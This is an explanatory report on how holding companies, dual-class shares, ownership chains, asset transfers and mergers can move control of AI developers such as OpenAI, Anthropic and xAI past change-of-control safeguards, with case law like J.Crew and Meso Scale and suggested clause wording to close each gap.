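# How corporate reorganisations can shift control of AI developers past change-of-control safeguards

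## What counts as control of an AI developer, and what is a change-of-control safeguard?

A change-of-control safeguard is a rule that gives someone a right when control of a company changes, such as the right to hear about a deal in advance, to refuse it, to get a loan repaid or to open a government review. Companies of every sort operate under such rules, but this report covers those that bind AI developers, the companies that train AI models and decide on their release. Some of these safeguards exist because founders, charities or governments wanted a lasting say in who directs the technology. Most have no effect until a defined event, the trigger, occurs. A corporate reorganisation changes which companies own which, or who holds their shares, and it can shift power over a developer without the trigger occurring.

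Most of the evidence comes from four developers. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a trust that elects most of its directors. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Readers need to know some company law to understand these developers' documents.

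### Shares, votes and directors

A share normally gives its holder a claim on the company's value and a vote, but not the right to run the business. Delaware law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a company's affairs under the direction of a board of directors unless the charter, the founding document the company files with the state, provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors and can usually remove them by majority vote. The board or the company's bylaws determine who becomes chief executive. Shareholders vote directly on a few major decisions, chiefly charter amendments, mergers and the sale of substantially all the company's assets.

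Control is the power to decide what a company does, and it usually comes from being able to choose or remove most of the directors. American securities rules define it more loosely, as the power to direct management and policies through voting shares "or otherwise", according to the summary in Mondaq's *Affiliate Status Under SEC and Nasdaq Rules*.

The word "otherwise" can matter a great deal. Two funds that had lent money to MPower Financing, a student lender short of cash, owned 25.5% of its common stock. In return for emergency funding, they got the right to appoint seven directors, a majority of the board, and a veto over mergers, new debt, charter changes and the hiring and firing of management. They also got an option to convert debt into shares, which would have raised their holding to about 85%. There was no merger, and the funds' right to appoint a board majority did not depend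 on converting the debt. Yet neither side in the later lawsuit disputed that this was a change-of-control transaction, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

### Why votes and ownership come apart

The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter gives each share one vote by default but lets a company's charter set any other number. Suppose a company has 100 shares of equal value. The founder owns 10 shares with ten votes each, an investor owns 60 with one vote each, and other people own 30 with one vote each. The founder then casts 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, while owning 10% of the company by value. The investor owns 60% and casts 31.6% of the votes.

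If the extra votes last only while the founder holds the shares, and the founder sells all ten to a stranger, the total falls to 100 votes, of which the stranger has 10. The investor now controls the company with 60 votes, without having bought or signed anything. Bumble, the dating-app company, had a similar charter. Vice Chancellor Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery described it as giving a share ten votes when certain named holders held it and one vote when anyone else did.

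The gap between votes and economic ownership is as wide at real developers. In April 2026 Musk had roughly 79% of SpaceX's votes but about 42% of its equity, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). SpaceX's later prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), put his voting power after the stock listing at about 82.4%. Large institutional investors dislike such arrangements, and their association, CII (2026), supports "one share, one vote". Agreements can also separate votes from economic ownership. A shareholder can appoint a proxy to vote, or transfer the shares to a voting trustee, and still own the economic value. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes shares that belong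 to two charities.

Special shares, at the far end, carry a particular power whatever their economic value. A Delaware charter may let one class of shares elect some or most of the directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. The charter may also give some directors more votes than others, so that a minority of directors holds a majority of board votes. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business but appoints and removes every director.

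Anthropic has three kinds of special share, none with any economic rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock listing, the trust's shares elect a majority of the board, while a single share held for the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Employees receive the third kind, which carries votes only on limited matters. A change-of-control clause would therefore treat the founders as controlling Anthropic if it counted general votes, but the trust if it counted board seats. Anthropic falls into the Nasdaq exchange's "controlled company" category because of the trust's power over the board, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*.

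### Groups of companies

A company that controls another is its parent, and the other is its subsidiary. A holding company's main business is owning shares in other companies. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same person controls both. A federal definition in eCFR's *Affiliate* lists interlocking management among the signs of control. Two companies can therefore be affiliates without owning shares in each other. This matters because contracts often don't count a transfer between affiliates as a transfer. In a merger, two companies combine under a statute, usually after both boards and the shareholders have approved, and one survives with the property and debts of both.

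OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, or PBCs. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors need only make a decision that is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" to satisfy this duty. They owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to benefit.

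### What a controller gets to decide

Most safety concerns depend on the decision to release a model, which executives tend to make. Under Anthropic's own policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. Sharma (2026) explained in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the board and the trust must both approve when the case for release relies heavily on the argument that rival systems already pose the same risks. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee decides, though a safety committee within the nonprofit can halt a release.

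Control over these decisions is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* pointed out that Anthropic's trust, for instance, has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. It can only choose directors who might. A legal power may also fail when it is used. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, but employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were set to leave. Legal documents therefore establish who has the authority to decide, but they are weaker evidence of who would prevail in a dispute.

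Safety spending also depends on budgets that the board approves or leaves to management. These budgets include the cost of delaying a launch. Sharma proposes that finance chiefs model a 90-day delay before each launch, including ongoing computing bills and customer obligations, because a company that cannot afford to pause has in effect already decided to launch.

Selling the company requires board approval and usually a shareholder vote, so a majority of votes counts directly. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Management can usually license the weights without a shareholder vote, unless the deal amounts to disposing of substantially everything the company owns. Someone who controls a developer can therefore pass its most valuable asset to another company with fewer approvals than a merger would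 need.

### The five parts of a safeguard

A hypothetical loan to a developer called DevCo might include this clause: "If any person other than the Founder and the Founder's affiliates acquires more than 50% of the votes in DevCo, DevCo must repay this loan at once." The clause has five parts.

- The company it watches is DevCo.
- The event is an acquisition of votes.
- The threshold is 50%.
- The exemption covers the Founder and affiliates, whom lawyers call permitted holders.
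- The consequence is repayment. In other safeguards it may be notice, a right to consent, the loss of a right such as a licence, or an official review.

A reorganisation can avoid the clause through any of its parts except the consequence. If DevCo's parent changes hands, nobody has acquired votes in DevCo itself, and a court may have to decide whether the wording covers a change in the parent's ownership. If a lender gains the right to name the board, as at MPower, it gains control without acquiring votes. The exemption leaves the most room for avoidance, since a company that the Founder sets up next week is an affiliate from its first day.

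Ownership thresholds are unreliable because no single percentage marks where control begins. Delaware's default rule elects directors by plurality, so the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority. A 40% shareholder can therefore win every board election if the other shareholders are scattered or don't vote, without ever triggering a clause set at 50%. Other bodies of law set lower thresholds. US banking law treats a holding of 25% of any class of voting shares as control, and in securities practice, according to Mondaq, a 10% holding typically creates a presumption of affiliate status, which the holder can rebut.

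Avoiding a safeguard is sometimes not worth the trouble. A developer with cash can repay the loan, and a duty to give notice delays a deal only until the notice period ends. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman) describes an early design of Anthropic's trust that gave the trustees advance notice of certain key board actions. Such notice is useful mainly to someone who can also replace directors.

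The PBC duty is weak in a different way. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported for Anthropic's listing, $2 million is about 1/750,000 of the company, so finding a qualified plaintiff should be easy. Winning is harder. When shareholders of MPower, also a PBC, sued over its rescue financing, the Court of Chancery dismissed the case in July 2026. The plaintiffs had challenged the search for a better price but never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other interests. The court also held that directors of a PBC, unlike those of an ordinary company, have no duty to seek the best price for shareholders when control is sold. They can therefore refuse a high offer from an unsuitable buyer, but they can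 also accept a low offer if they keep good records of their deliberations.

The main kinds of safeguard differ in who can invoke them and what happens next.

| Kind | How it works |
|---|---|
| Charter rights and special shares | Holders of a class of shares elect directors or must approve a merger or charter change |
| Contract clauses | A lender (as with xAI's debt), licensor or investor may demand repayment, refuse consent or end the deal |
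| Undertakings to attorneys general | A state's chief law officer can hold the company to promises made in return for not opposing a restructuring |
| Merger and foreign-investment review | A government body may examine a deal and then block it or attach conditions |
| AI statutes | Duties such as safety reporting fall on whichever company meets the legal definition of a developer |

Several of the safeguards in the table apply even without a change of control. A special share that elects directors operates every year, and an AI statute applies whether or not there is a sale. The table includes them because a reorganisation can leave them in place at a company where they no longer have any practical effect.

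### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Talk of a developer "changing hands" covers three different results.

Change-of-control clauses exist for cases where control passes to someone new. Examples are MPower's lenders and the investor in the 100-share company, who gained control because someone else sold shares.

The same person can also keep control but escape a constraint. Suppose the 100-share company is a Delaware PBC. Until 2020, the statute required a supermajority of shareholders to give up that status, but it no longer does. Unless the charter has stricter requirements, a founder with 52.6% of the votes can now remove the public purpose if the board agrees. The founder still controls the company, so a clause triggered by a new controller would not apply. Mergers between affiliates raise the same possibility. SpaceX's prospectus describes xAI's purchase of X in March 2025 and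 SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 as transactions "between entities under common control". This accounting treatment is decent evidence that Musk was the controller throughout, but it doesn't show whether a lender or anyone else lost a protection.

Finally, the valuable work can move to another company while control of the developer stays where it was. Suppose a trust holds a special share in a developer, and the developer licenses its weights to a sister company, which then hires the researchers and takes over the computing contracts. The trust keeps its share and still elects the developer's board, but that board has very little left to decide. A clause about votes or a veto over charter amendments would not cover this. Only a limit on moving assets, staff or licences would.

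## How can a reorganisation move voting power without setting off a safeguard?

Developer D is an invented company with 100 ordinary shares, each carrying one vote. Its founder holds 30 and investors hold the other 70, with no investor holding more than ten. A trust holds a special share that elects three of D's five directors, and the ordinary shareholders elect the other two. D's bank loan has a change-of-control clause that lets the bank demand repayment if anyone except a permitted holder gains more than 50% of D's votes.

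The founder would like more power than 30 votes provide, and can get it in three steps.

### Step 1: a new parent company

The founder sets up a holding company, H. All the ordinary shareholders swap their D shares for the same number of H shares. H now holds D's 100 ordinary shares, and the founder has 30% of H and the investors have 70%. The trust keeps its special share in D.

Read literally, the clause is triggered even though nobody has gained any influence, because H has gone from having no votes in D to having all of them. Contracts of this kind normally treat a company as a person, and D could not have listed H as a permitted holder when it took out the loan because H didn't exist yet.

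A letter in the files of the FTC, one of the US agencies that review mergers, describes a similar share-for-share swap under British law. Its writer insisted that there was "absolutely no change of control", since the new parent would have the same shareholders and directors as the old company. That fairly describes who holds power, but D's clause depends on votes in D, and a bank that wanted its money back, perhaps because interest rates had risen, could rely on that wording.

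Borrowers therefore negotiate an exemption for a new parent with the same owners. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, has one in a recent bond contract. Its *9.625% Senior Notes due 2032 Indenture* (2026) treats a holding company as a permitted holder if it has 100% of CoreWeave's votes and if, when it acquired them, no outsider had more than 50% of the holding company. H would easily meet both conditions.

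The ownership test applies when the holding company takes over, so a later change in its ownership doesn't end its exemption. This would leave a large gap if another sentence of the contract didn't apply the 50% test to the holding company's shareholders. But shares that a permitted holder owns never count towards anyone else's total, and the holding company is itself a permitted holder. An outsider who bought 60% of the holding company could therefore argue that they held none of CoreWeave's votes. A court would probably reject a reading that left the 50% test on the holding company's shareholders without effect, but the bondholders would first have to win that argument.

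Another way to install a holding company is a merger under the Delaware Code's *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations*, which a board can carry out without a shareholder vote unless the company's charter expressly requires one. D would create H as a subsidiary, H would create its own subsidiary, and that subsidiary would merge into D. D would survive as H's subsidiary. Lawyers call this a reverse triangular merger, and courts have had to decide whether it counts as a transfer.

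The conditions of this shortcut protect a special share fairly well. Every D share must become an H share with the same rights, so the trust would elect three of H's five directors. H's charter must match D's, and D's directors must become H's directors. After the reorganisation, H's shareholders must also approve anything that needs the approval of D's shareholders, except the election and removal of D's directors, which H decides as D's only shareholder.

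The trust is worse off under the founder's direct swap. There is no merger, so D's board, most of which the trust elected, has nothing to approve. Unless D's charter restricts share transfers, the trust can't object. It keeps its power in D, but the other shareholders now hold shares in a company above D, where the trust has no power.

### Step 2: ten votes a share

H now amends its charter so that each of the founder's 30 shares carries ten votes. The founder then has 300 of the 370 votes, or 81%, and still owns 30% of the equity. To pass the amendment, the founder would need approval from H's board and, under the usual majority rule, 21 of the investors' 70 votes. Investors might agree because the founder threatens to leave, or because the amendment comes with a stock listing that lets them sell.

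D's own share register is unchanged. It listed H with 100 ordinary shares before the amendment and it lists H with 100 afterwards.

A clause that covers only changes in D's direct holder is therefore not triggered. The only such change was H becoming the direct holder at Step 1, and the new-parent exemption allowed it.

A look-through rule counts the votes of the people behind H. By that measure nobody had more than 50% after Step 1, so the rule doesn't need a separate exemption for new parents. At Step 2 the founder goes from 30% to 81%, which triggers the clause if its wording covers someone who gains votes without buying anything. A clause about a person who "acquires shares" might not. CoreWeave's wording is safer because it covers anyone who "is or becomes" the beneficial owner of more than half the votes. Under US securities rules, a beneficial owner is anyone who can vote a share or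 direct how someone else votes it.

If the look-through rule exempts the founder, an increase in the founder's voting power does not trigger it either. A lender can easily justify such an exemption when it signs, because it is lending to the founder's company and would be happy for the founder to stay. But a founder who goes from 30% of the votes to 81% no longer needs the support of other shareholders. If the exemption names the founder without limiting their votes, it still applies after that change.

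CoreWeave's exemption covers three named founders as well as current and former managers, officers, directors and employees who own shares, along with their heirs and successors. A former employee who owned shares and gathered 81% of the votes would therefore be a permitted holder.

Two other features of CoreWeave's contract would weaken D's clause further. First, the trigger does not apply while permitted holders can appoint a majority of the board. If D's bank had used this wording and listed the trust as a permitted holder, an outsider could buy all 100 ordinary shares without setting it off, because the trust would still appoint three of the five directors. Second, CoreWeave's contract distinguishes a change of control from a "triggering event", which also requires a ratings event. A buyer who takes control without a ratings event becomes a permitted holder, along with its affiliates,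 so whatever the buyer's group later does with its votes is exempt too.

Step 2 changes less for the trust than the 81% figure suggests, because the trust still elects three of D's directors and H can't remove them without cause. Through H, the founder chooses the other two directors and casts every ordinary vote on a merger or a charter amendment. D's board can still replace the chief executive or stop a release. The founder's best option is to leave the board as it is and reduce the number of decisions it makes.

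### Step 3: the next model goes elsewhere

H creates a second subsidiary, E, and puts the next model there. E employs the researchers, owns the chips and holds the weights. H owns all of E and chooses its board, and the founder, who has 81% of the votes, decides who sits on H's board. The trust has no rights in E. D keeps selling its existing models, and the trust still elects D's directors.

None of the three clauses fires, because no votes in D have moved at any level.

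Some clauses also cover the sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets. CoreWeave's does, and it counts a series of related sales as one. It would still be unlikely to apply to a sale to E, because it exempts sales to a company controlled by the seller's parent or a permitted holder, as E would be. And if E recruits D's researchers one by one, buys new chips and trains a model from scratch, D has not sold anything. The result resembles a licence-and-hire deal between unrelated companies, except that both belong to H.

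The trust's directors can refuse to license D's existing weights to E or to transfer D's chip contracts, if management brings the question to the board. They have no say if E needs only people and money.

Money is the harder of the two for the founder. Almeida and Wolfenzon (2005) argued that families build chains of companies partly because a firm they already control can use its retained earnings to fund a new one. H can't rely on D's earnings to fund E, because D's board decides whether to pay them out to H. But H can sell new shares and spend the proceeds on E. Investors who expect the next model to be worth more than the last one have good reason to buy those shares, because H owns both companies.

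### Ownership chains

The founder needed a charter amendment to get 81% of H's votes, but a chain of companies can separate control from ownership using only ordinary one-vote shares.

Suppose the founder owns 51% of a company called T, T owns 51% of H, and H owns 51% of D. Outsiders own the rest at each level. The founder chooses T's board, which votes T's shares and so chooses H's board, which casts 51% of D's votes. The founder's claim on D's value, though, is 51% of 51% of 51%:

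0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.133, or about 13%.

If D were an ordinary company, the founder would in practice control all of its shareholder votes with 13% of the value. But the trust's special share in D would still be an obstacle to controlling the board.

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, gave the general rule that the controller's economic stake is the product of the stakes at every level. They treat 50% at each level as enough for control, so a chain of n companies leaves the controller with 0.5ⁿ of the value. That is 12.5% with three companies and about 0.1% with ten, and adding more companies can reduce it without limit.

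Real chains often use smaller stakes. Li Ka-shing's family in Hong Kong held 35% of a public company, Cheung Kong, which held 44% of the group's main operating company. The family's share of the operating company's value was therefore about 15% (35% × 44%). Under a clause with a 50% threshold, neither stake would have counted as control.

Chains of ownership can also be combined with shares that carry unequal votes. Around 1990, the Wallenberg family's trusts in Sweden had about 20% of the equity and 40% of the votes in the holding company Investor. Investor had less than 7% of the equity in Electrolux, the appliance maker, but about 95% of its votes. The trusts' economic stake in Electrolux through Investor was therefore below 1.4%.

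Companies can also own shares in each other. Suppose a founder holds 10% of each of two companies, and each company holds 41% of the other. The founder can then direct 51% of the votes in both. Shareholders outside the pair, including the founder, own only 59% of each company, so the founder's 10% amounts to 10/59 of the value, or about 17%. According to Bebchuk and colleagues, such cross-holdings are often said to be popular in Asia because they make it harder to see who is in control.

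The result of a look-through rule depends on how it counts indirect votes. In the three-company chain, multiplying the stakes gives the founder 13% of D's votes, too few to trigger the clause. The clause is triggered if the rule instead credits whoever controls a company with all the votes that company casts, because the founder then has 51%. CoreWeave's contract uses this second method, but it attributes a parent company's votes only to someone who holds at least half of the votes in that parent. The Li family's holdings would not have met that threshold at the first link.

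A long chain can also change how a controller behaves, even if the controller stays the same. Bebchuk and colleagues modelled someone choosing between two projects. One is worth more in total, while the other gives the controller a larger private benefit, such as business for another company the controller owns. A controller with a fraction α of the equity picks the worse project whenever

value given up < (1 − α)/α × extra private benefit.

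If the worse project brings the controller an extra private benefit equal to 3% of that project's value, a controller with half the equity will accept a loss of up to 3% of that value to get it. With the founder's 30% stake in H, the limit rises to 7%. With 13%, at the bottom of the chain, it is nearly 20%, and with 10% it is 27%. The model leaves out courts, lenders and the controller's reputation, which may restrain this behaviour. Still, a bank that exempted the founder because the founder had a lot of money at stake in D would want to know when that stake had fallen by more than half, and it can't learn this from an exemption based on the founder's name.

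### Moving votes without an obvious purchase

Some ways of gaining control are less noticeable than adding a parent company or creating a new class of shares. They are easiest to follow in D's original structure, which had 100 votes and no holding company.

Suppose D had also issued 120 non-voting shares to a chip supplier, on terms that give each share one vote once the supplier sells it. A competitor buys all of them. D now has 220 votes, of which the competitor holds 120 (54.5%), and the founder's share has fallen from 30% to under 14%. The sale triggers D's clause because the competitor has gained more than half the votes. It might not trigger a clause about transfers of voting shares, since the shares had no votes when the supplier sold them. If the supplier instead sells 60 shares to each of two buyers, each gets 27.3% of the votes, and the sales don't trigger even D's clause unless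 it counts the buyers together.

Proxies and voting agreements can transfer voting power without transferring shares. If a cloud company buys 26 of D's shares and persuades investors with another 25 to let it vote theirs, it owns 26% of D but controls 51% of the votes. This wouldn't trigger a clause based on ownership, but it should trigger one based on beneficial ownership.

CoreWeave's contract counts beneficial ownership, with exceptions. An agreement to buy shares doesn't count until the purchase is complete, and neither does a related voting agreement. This is sensible because buyers routinely ask large shareholders to promise their votes for a merger, and without the exception a deal that later collapsed could trigger the clause. But it also lets a buyer secure votes before closing. An option to buy shares doesn't count either, as long as its holder can't direct the votes, and nor does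 a veto over their sale. The cloud company could hold options over 51% of D without triggering the clause, and D's management would know that the cloud company could take over whenever it chose to exercise them.

Voting power can also move when a shareholder is itself a company and that company is sold. Suppose the founder holds the ten-vote shares in H through a personal company, F, and sells F to a stranger. The stranger now controls 81% of H's votes, although H's register still lists F and D's register still lists H. A look-through rule catches the sale if it extends past F to F's new owner. It can fail if the contract names F as a permitted holder without requiring the founder to keep control of F, because the exemption would still apply under the stranger's ownership.

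CoreWeave's definition of a permitted holder includes trusts, partnerships and companies "for the benefit of" its managers and their families. Because the definition depends on who benefits rather than who votes, a family trust could give an outside trustee complete discretion over its votes and remain exempt.

Finally, a buyer can stop just short of the threshold. If it buys exactly 50 of D's 100 shares, it does not have more than 50%, but no merger can pass without it. It can also stop at 45 and wait. If D then buys back and cancels 11 shares from other investors, the buyer has 45 votes out of 89, or 50.6%, without buying another share. A clause triggered when someone "becomes" a majority holder is again safer than one triggered when someone "acquires" a majority.

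Contracts usually add together the shares of people who act as a group. But investors who vote alike without an agreement are not a group, and an unwritten agreement is hard to prove. CoreWeave's contract also excludes a permitted holder's shares from the total of any group they belong to. If the same wording applied to D, an outsider with 45 shares could sign a voting pact with an exempt founder who had 30. Together they would control 75% of the votes, but the clause would count only 45%.

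### How J.Crew moved its brand

A company can move its most valuable asset out of a safeguard's reach without changing its owners or their votes, as the American clothing retailer J.Crew did. The safeguard protected J.Crew's lenders. According to its annual report for fiscal 2016, the company owed them about $1.5 billion and had pledged substantially all its assets as security.

A parent company of J.Crew had separate, unsecured debts due in 2019. J.Crew needed something to offer those creditors in exchange for more time, but its trademarks were already security for the main loan.

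The loan contract's restrictions applied to J.Crew and its "restricted subsidiaries". Under certain conditions, J.Crew's board could designate other subsidiaries as unrestricted, which exempted them. The New York Supreme Court's *Eaton Vance Mgt. v Wilmington Sav. Fund Socy* (2018), a trial-court ruling in the dispute that followed, noted that the contract barred J.Crew from transferring the lenders' collateral to anything but a restricted subsidiary. But the contract also had exceptions for investments.

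Torys' *The J.Crew "trap door" and its implications for the future* (2019) explained how J.Crew combined three permissions. The first let the borrower and its guarantors invest at least $150 million in restricted subsidiaries. The second let restricted subsidiaries invest at least $100 million in unrestricted ones. The third let a restricted subsidiary pass on to an unrestricted one, with no dollar limit, whatever it had financed with the proceeds of an investment it had received.

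J.Crew used the two exceptions with dollar limits, which add up to $250 million, to move 72.04% of its trademarks, a share worth $250 million, to a restricted subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. The Cayman company then used the exception for proceeds to pass that share to an unrestricted subsidiary. A later licence agreement between J.Crew companies lists five assignments in 2016, the last to the company that licensed the brand back that December. J.Crew's shops could still use the name, but J.Crew now had to pay for it.

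King & Spalding's *How did they do it J. Crew* pointed out that the exceptions didn't limit what kind of asset J.Crew could invest. An exception that makes sense for cash therefore also covered the brand. It is doubtful that trademarks could count as "proceeds", but nobody litigated the point. Torys reported that lenders' lawyers now try to limit such exceptions to cash from third parties and consider excluding core assets like intellectual property.

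The brand companies could then borrow against the trademarks. In 2017, the parent's creditors swapped $566.5 million of old notes for $250 million of new ones secured on the brand, plus shares in a company further up the group (Milbank, 2017). J.Crew kept the exclusive right to use the trademarks throughout.

After J.Crew asked the court to declare the transfer lawful, the agent for its main lenders filed counterclaims. But J.Crew then asked the lenders to ratify the transfer, and about 85% agreed. As part of the deal, it bought back $150 million of loans from those who consented. A minority holding roughly a tenth of the loan sued. In 2017 the court refused to stop the deal, and the next year it dismissed most of the claims.

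One claim survived because the contract required every lender to consent to a transfer of "all or substantially all" of the collateral. The New York Appellate Division upheld that result in *Eaton Vance Mgt. v. Wilmington Sav. Fund Socy., FSB* (2019). Neither ruling decided whether the original transfer had complied with the contract. J.Crew succeeded as much by winning over most of the lenders as by using the exceptions.

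D's trust is better protected than those lenders in one respect. It is the only holder of its special share, so a majority of other holders can't waive its rights. But it is more exposed in other respects. J.Crew had to take the trademarks away from the lenders, which left a record and gave them something to sue over, whereas D could license a copy of its weights to E and keep the original. The next model also doesn't exist yet, so E can build it without moving anything that a ban would cover, while J.Crew needed three exceptions to get around a ban on moving its brand.

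Lenders responded to J.Crew with "J.Crew blockers", clauses that restrict transfers of important intellectual property to unrestricted subsidiaries. Proskauer described a borrower that avoided even a stricter version by moving assets to a joint venture in which it held only a minority stake. Under most loan contracts, such a venture isn't a subsidiary of any kind, so a rule about subsidiaries doesn't apply to it. E isn't D's subsidiary either, because both belong to H, so a blocker in D's loan contract that covered only D's subsidiaries wouldn't apply to E. A separate limit on dealings with affiliates might, but such limits usually require fair terms rather than forbidding the deal.

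Exceptions like those J.Crew used still exist. CoreWeave's contract has 29 exceptions to its definition of an asset sale, including ordinary-course licences of intellectual property and an annual allowance of at least $775 million, which the company can carry over to other years. If a transaction also qualifies as a permitted investment, CoreWeave can choose how to divide it between the categories. A lender, or a trust in D's position, would have to work out what a company could do by combining several exceptions.

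### Which wording would catch each move

The middle column lists the parts of the DevCo loan clause: the company it covers, the event, the threshold and the exemption. The wording is a starting point, and it can't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to it.

| Move | Part it avoids | Wording that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders swap D shares for H shares, and the trust stays in D | Exemption, if it covers new parents | "H is exempt only while nobody holds over 50% of its votes and the trust has the same special share in H" |
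| H gives some shares ten votes each | Company watched | "Votes in D or in any company above it" |
| The founder goes from 30% to 81% | Exemption | "The founder is exempt up to 35% of the votes" |
| A chain leaves the controller with 13% of the value | Threshold, if the rule multiplies stakes | "Whoever controls a company holds all the votes it can cast" |
| E builds the next model | Company watched and event | "The trust has the same rights in any affiliate that trains or holds advanced models" |
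| Non-voting shares gain votes on transfer | Event, if it is a transfer of voting shares | "Count every share with the votes it will have after the transfer" |
| Investors give someone else their votes | Event, if it is a purchase of shares | "Holds, or can direct, the votes by any arrangement" |
| The founder sells F, which holds the shares | Company watched, or exemption if F is named | "F is exempt only while the founder controls it" |
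| A buyer stops at 50%, or works with an exempt founder | Threshold and exemption | "Any person or group with 30% of the votes, counting every member's shares" |
| Assets pass through several exceptions to an unrestricted company | Exemption | "Despite any exception, only D may own the listed assets or license them exclusively" |

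## When does the law treat a merger as a transfer or a change of control?

A ban on transferring a licence, or a special share's veto over charter changes, works only if a court agrees that the event it names has happened. This is hard to predict for mergers because lawyers can usually achieve the same commercial result through several legal structures, and Delaware's courts judge each structure by its own rules.

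### How a reverse triangular merger works

Suppose a buyer, B, wants to acquire Developer D as it stood before the founder's reorganisation, when D had 100 ordinary shares and the trust's special share. If B buys D's assets, D has to assign each contract to B, and many contracts forbid assignment. If B buys D's shares, every shareholder has to agree to sell. A reverse triangular merger avoids both problems.

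1. B sets up a subsidiary, S, which has no business of its own.
2. B, S and D sign a merger agreement. Under the Delaware Code, D's board must approve it, and then holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote, who must get at least 20 days' notice of the meeting.
3. S merges into D. S ceases to exist and D survives.
4. The agreement turns D's old shares into cash or shares in B, and B's shares in S into shares in D. B now owns all of D.

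D's contracts normally stay in place because D is still the same legal person. Merger statutes move property out of the companies that disappear, and here only S disappears, which had nothing. According to Faegre Drinker's *Will Your Intellectual Property Rights Survive Your Merger*, most states' merger statutes once used the words "transferred to" for property passing to the survivor, but the states dropped those words so that a merger would not count as a transfer. Delaware's statute uses "vested in".

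If D merged into S instead, D would disappear and S would take over everything D owned. This is called a forward triangular merger. It is riskier for D's contracts, although a ban on transfers doesn't always cover it. In Star Cellular, a 1993 Delaware case, a partner in a mobile phone business disappeared in such a merger. The court found no forbidden transfer, because the clause didn't mention mergers and the other partners were no worse off.

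### Meso Scale and SQL Solutions

The leading Delaware case concerned IGEN's patents for medical tests. In 2003 the Swiss drug company Roche bought IGEN for $1.25 billion, after IGEN had moved the patents to a new company, BioVeris. Roche got only a licence for certain uses. Meso, a joint venture that claimed rights in the same technology, signed an agreement that barred any party from assigning its rights "by operation of law or otherwise" without the others' consent.

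Roche sought the patents again in 2007 by buying BioVeris for about $600 million through a reverse triangular merger. It had valued the patents internally at about $1.4 billion. Within months Roche had discontinued product lines, closed the research plant and given every employee a leaving date, but BioVeris survived as the legal owner of the patents.

Meso sued, arguing that Roche had in substance taken an assignment. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH* (2013), Vice Chancellor Parsons rejected this claim without a trial. He accepted that the clause could cover the patents, but BioVeris owned them both before and after the merger. Most legal commentators also said that such mergers assign nothing, so he thought the parties were unlikely to have expected the clause to cover one.

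Two years earlier Parsons had let the claim proceed, because the words "by operation of law" might plausibly cover a merger that worked like an assignment. That argument was more attractive because BioVeris had been emptied, but this did not affect the final result. A buyer could treat an AI developer the same way, keeping it as a shell that holds weights and licences while its staff leave.

A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in SQL Solutions v. Oracle in 1991. Sybase, a competitor of Oracle, had used a reverse triangular merger to buy a company that used Oracle's software under licence, and the company took the name SQL Solutions. The licence banned transfers without Oracle's consent. The court treated the change in the legal form of ownership as a transfer. Kaduboski (2013) notes in *Delaware Clarifies Impact of Common Merger Structure on Contractual Anti-Assignment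 Clauses* that the court gave weight to the harm to Oracle of having a competitor own its licensee.

Parsons declined to follow that ruling. Delaware courts had long held that buying all of a company's shares does not assign its contracts, and he saw no reason to treat a merger with the same result differently, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC, v. Roche Diagnostics GMBH* (2013) explains. It is safer to predict that courts will take his view, because the New York Law Journal (2011) found no later reported case that had followed SQL Solutions on a reverse triangular merger, and many practitioners regarded the decision as an outlier.

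But federal courts still share the concern behind SQL Solutions. They presume that a licence of intellectual property can't be transferred unless it says otherwise, because the owner should be able to choose who uses its work. Lorman's *Licenses Do Not Automatically Transfer in the Merger or Sale* describes the case of Novelis, a metals company formed when Alcan reorganised through a series of mergers. The licensed software stayed on the same computer at the same site, but a federal appeals court held that Novelis had infringed copyright because the company named in the licence no longer existed and nobody had asked the software's owner, Cincom, for permission.

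### A ban on assignment is not a change-of-control clause

A ban on assignment applies when the contract passes to a new holder, while a change-of-control clause applies when someone new takes control of the existing holder. According to Kaduboski, Parsons said Meso could have negotiated for a change-of-control clause, which would have covered Roche's purchase of BioVeris even though BioVeris assigned nothing.

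A ban on assignment and a clause about new controllers fail in different cases. Suppose D has a computing contract that contains both clauses.

| What happens to D | Does it breach the ban on assignment? | Does it set off the change-of-control clause? |
|---|---|---|
| B buys D's assets | Yes | Only if the clause covers asset sales |
| B buys all of D's shares | Normally no | Yes |
| B's subsidiary merges into D | No in Delaware, with some risk elsewhere | Yes |
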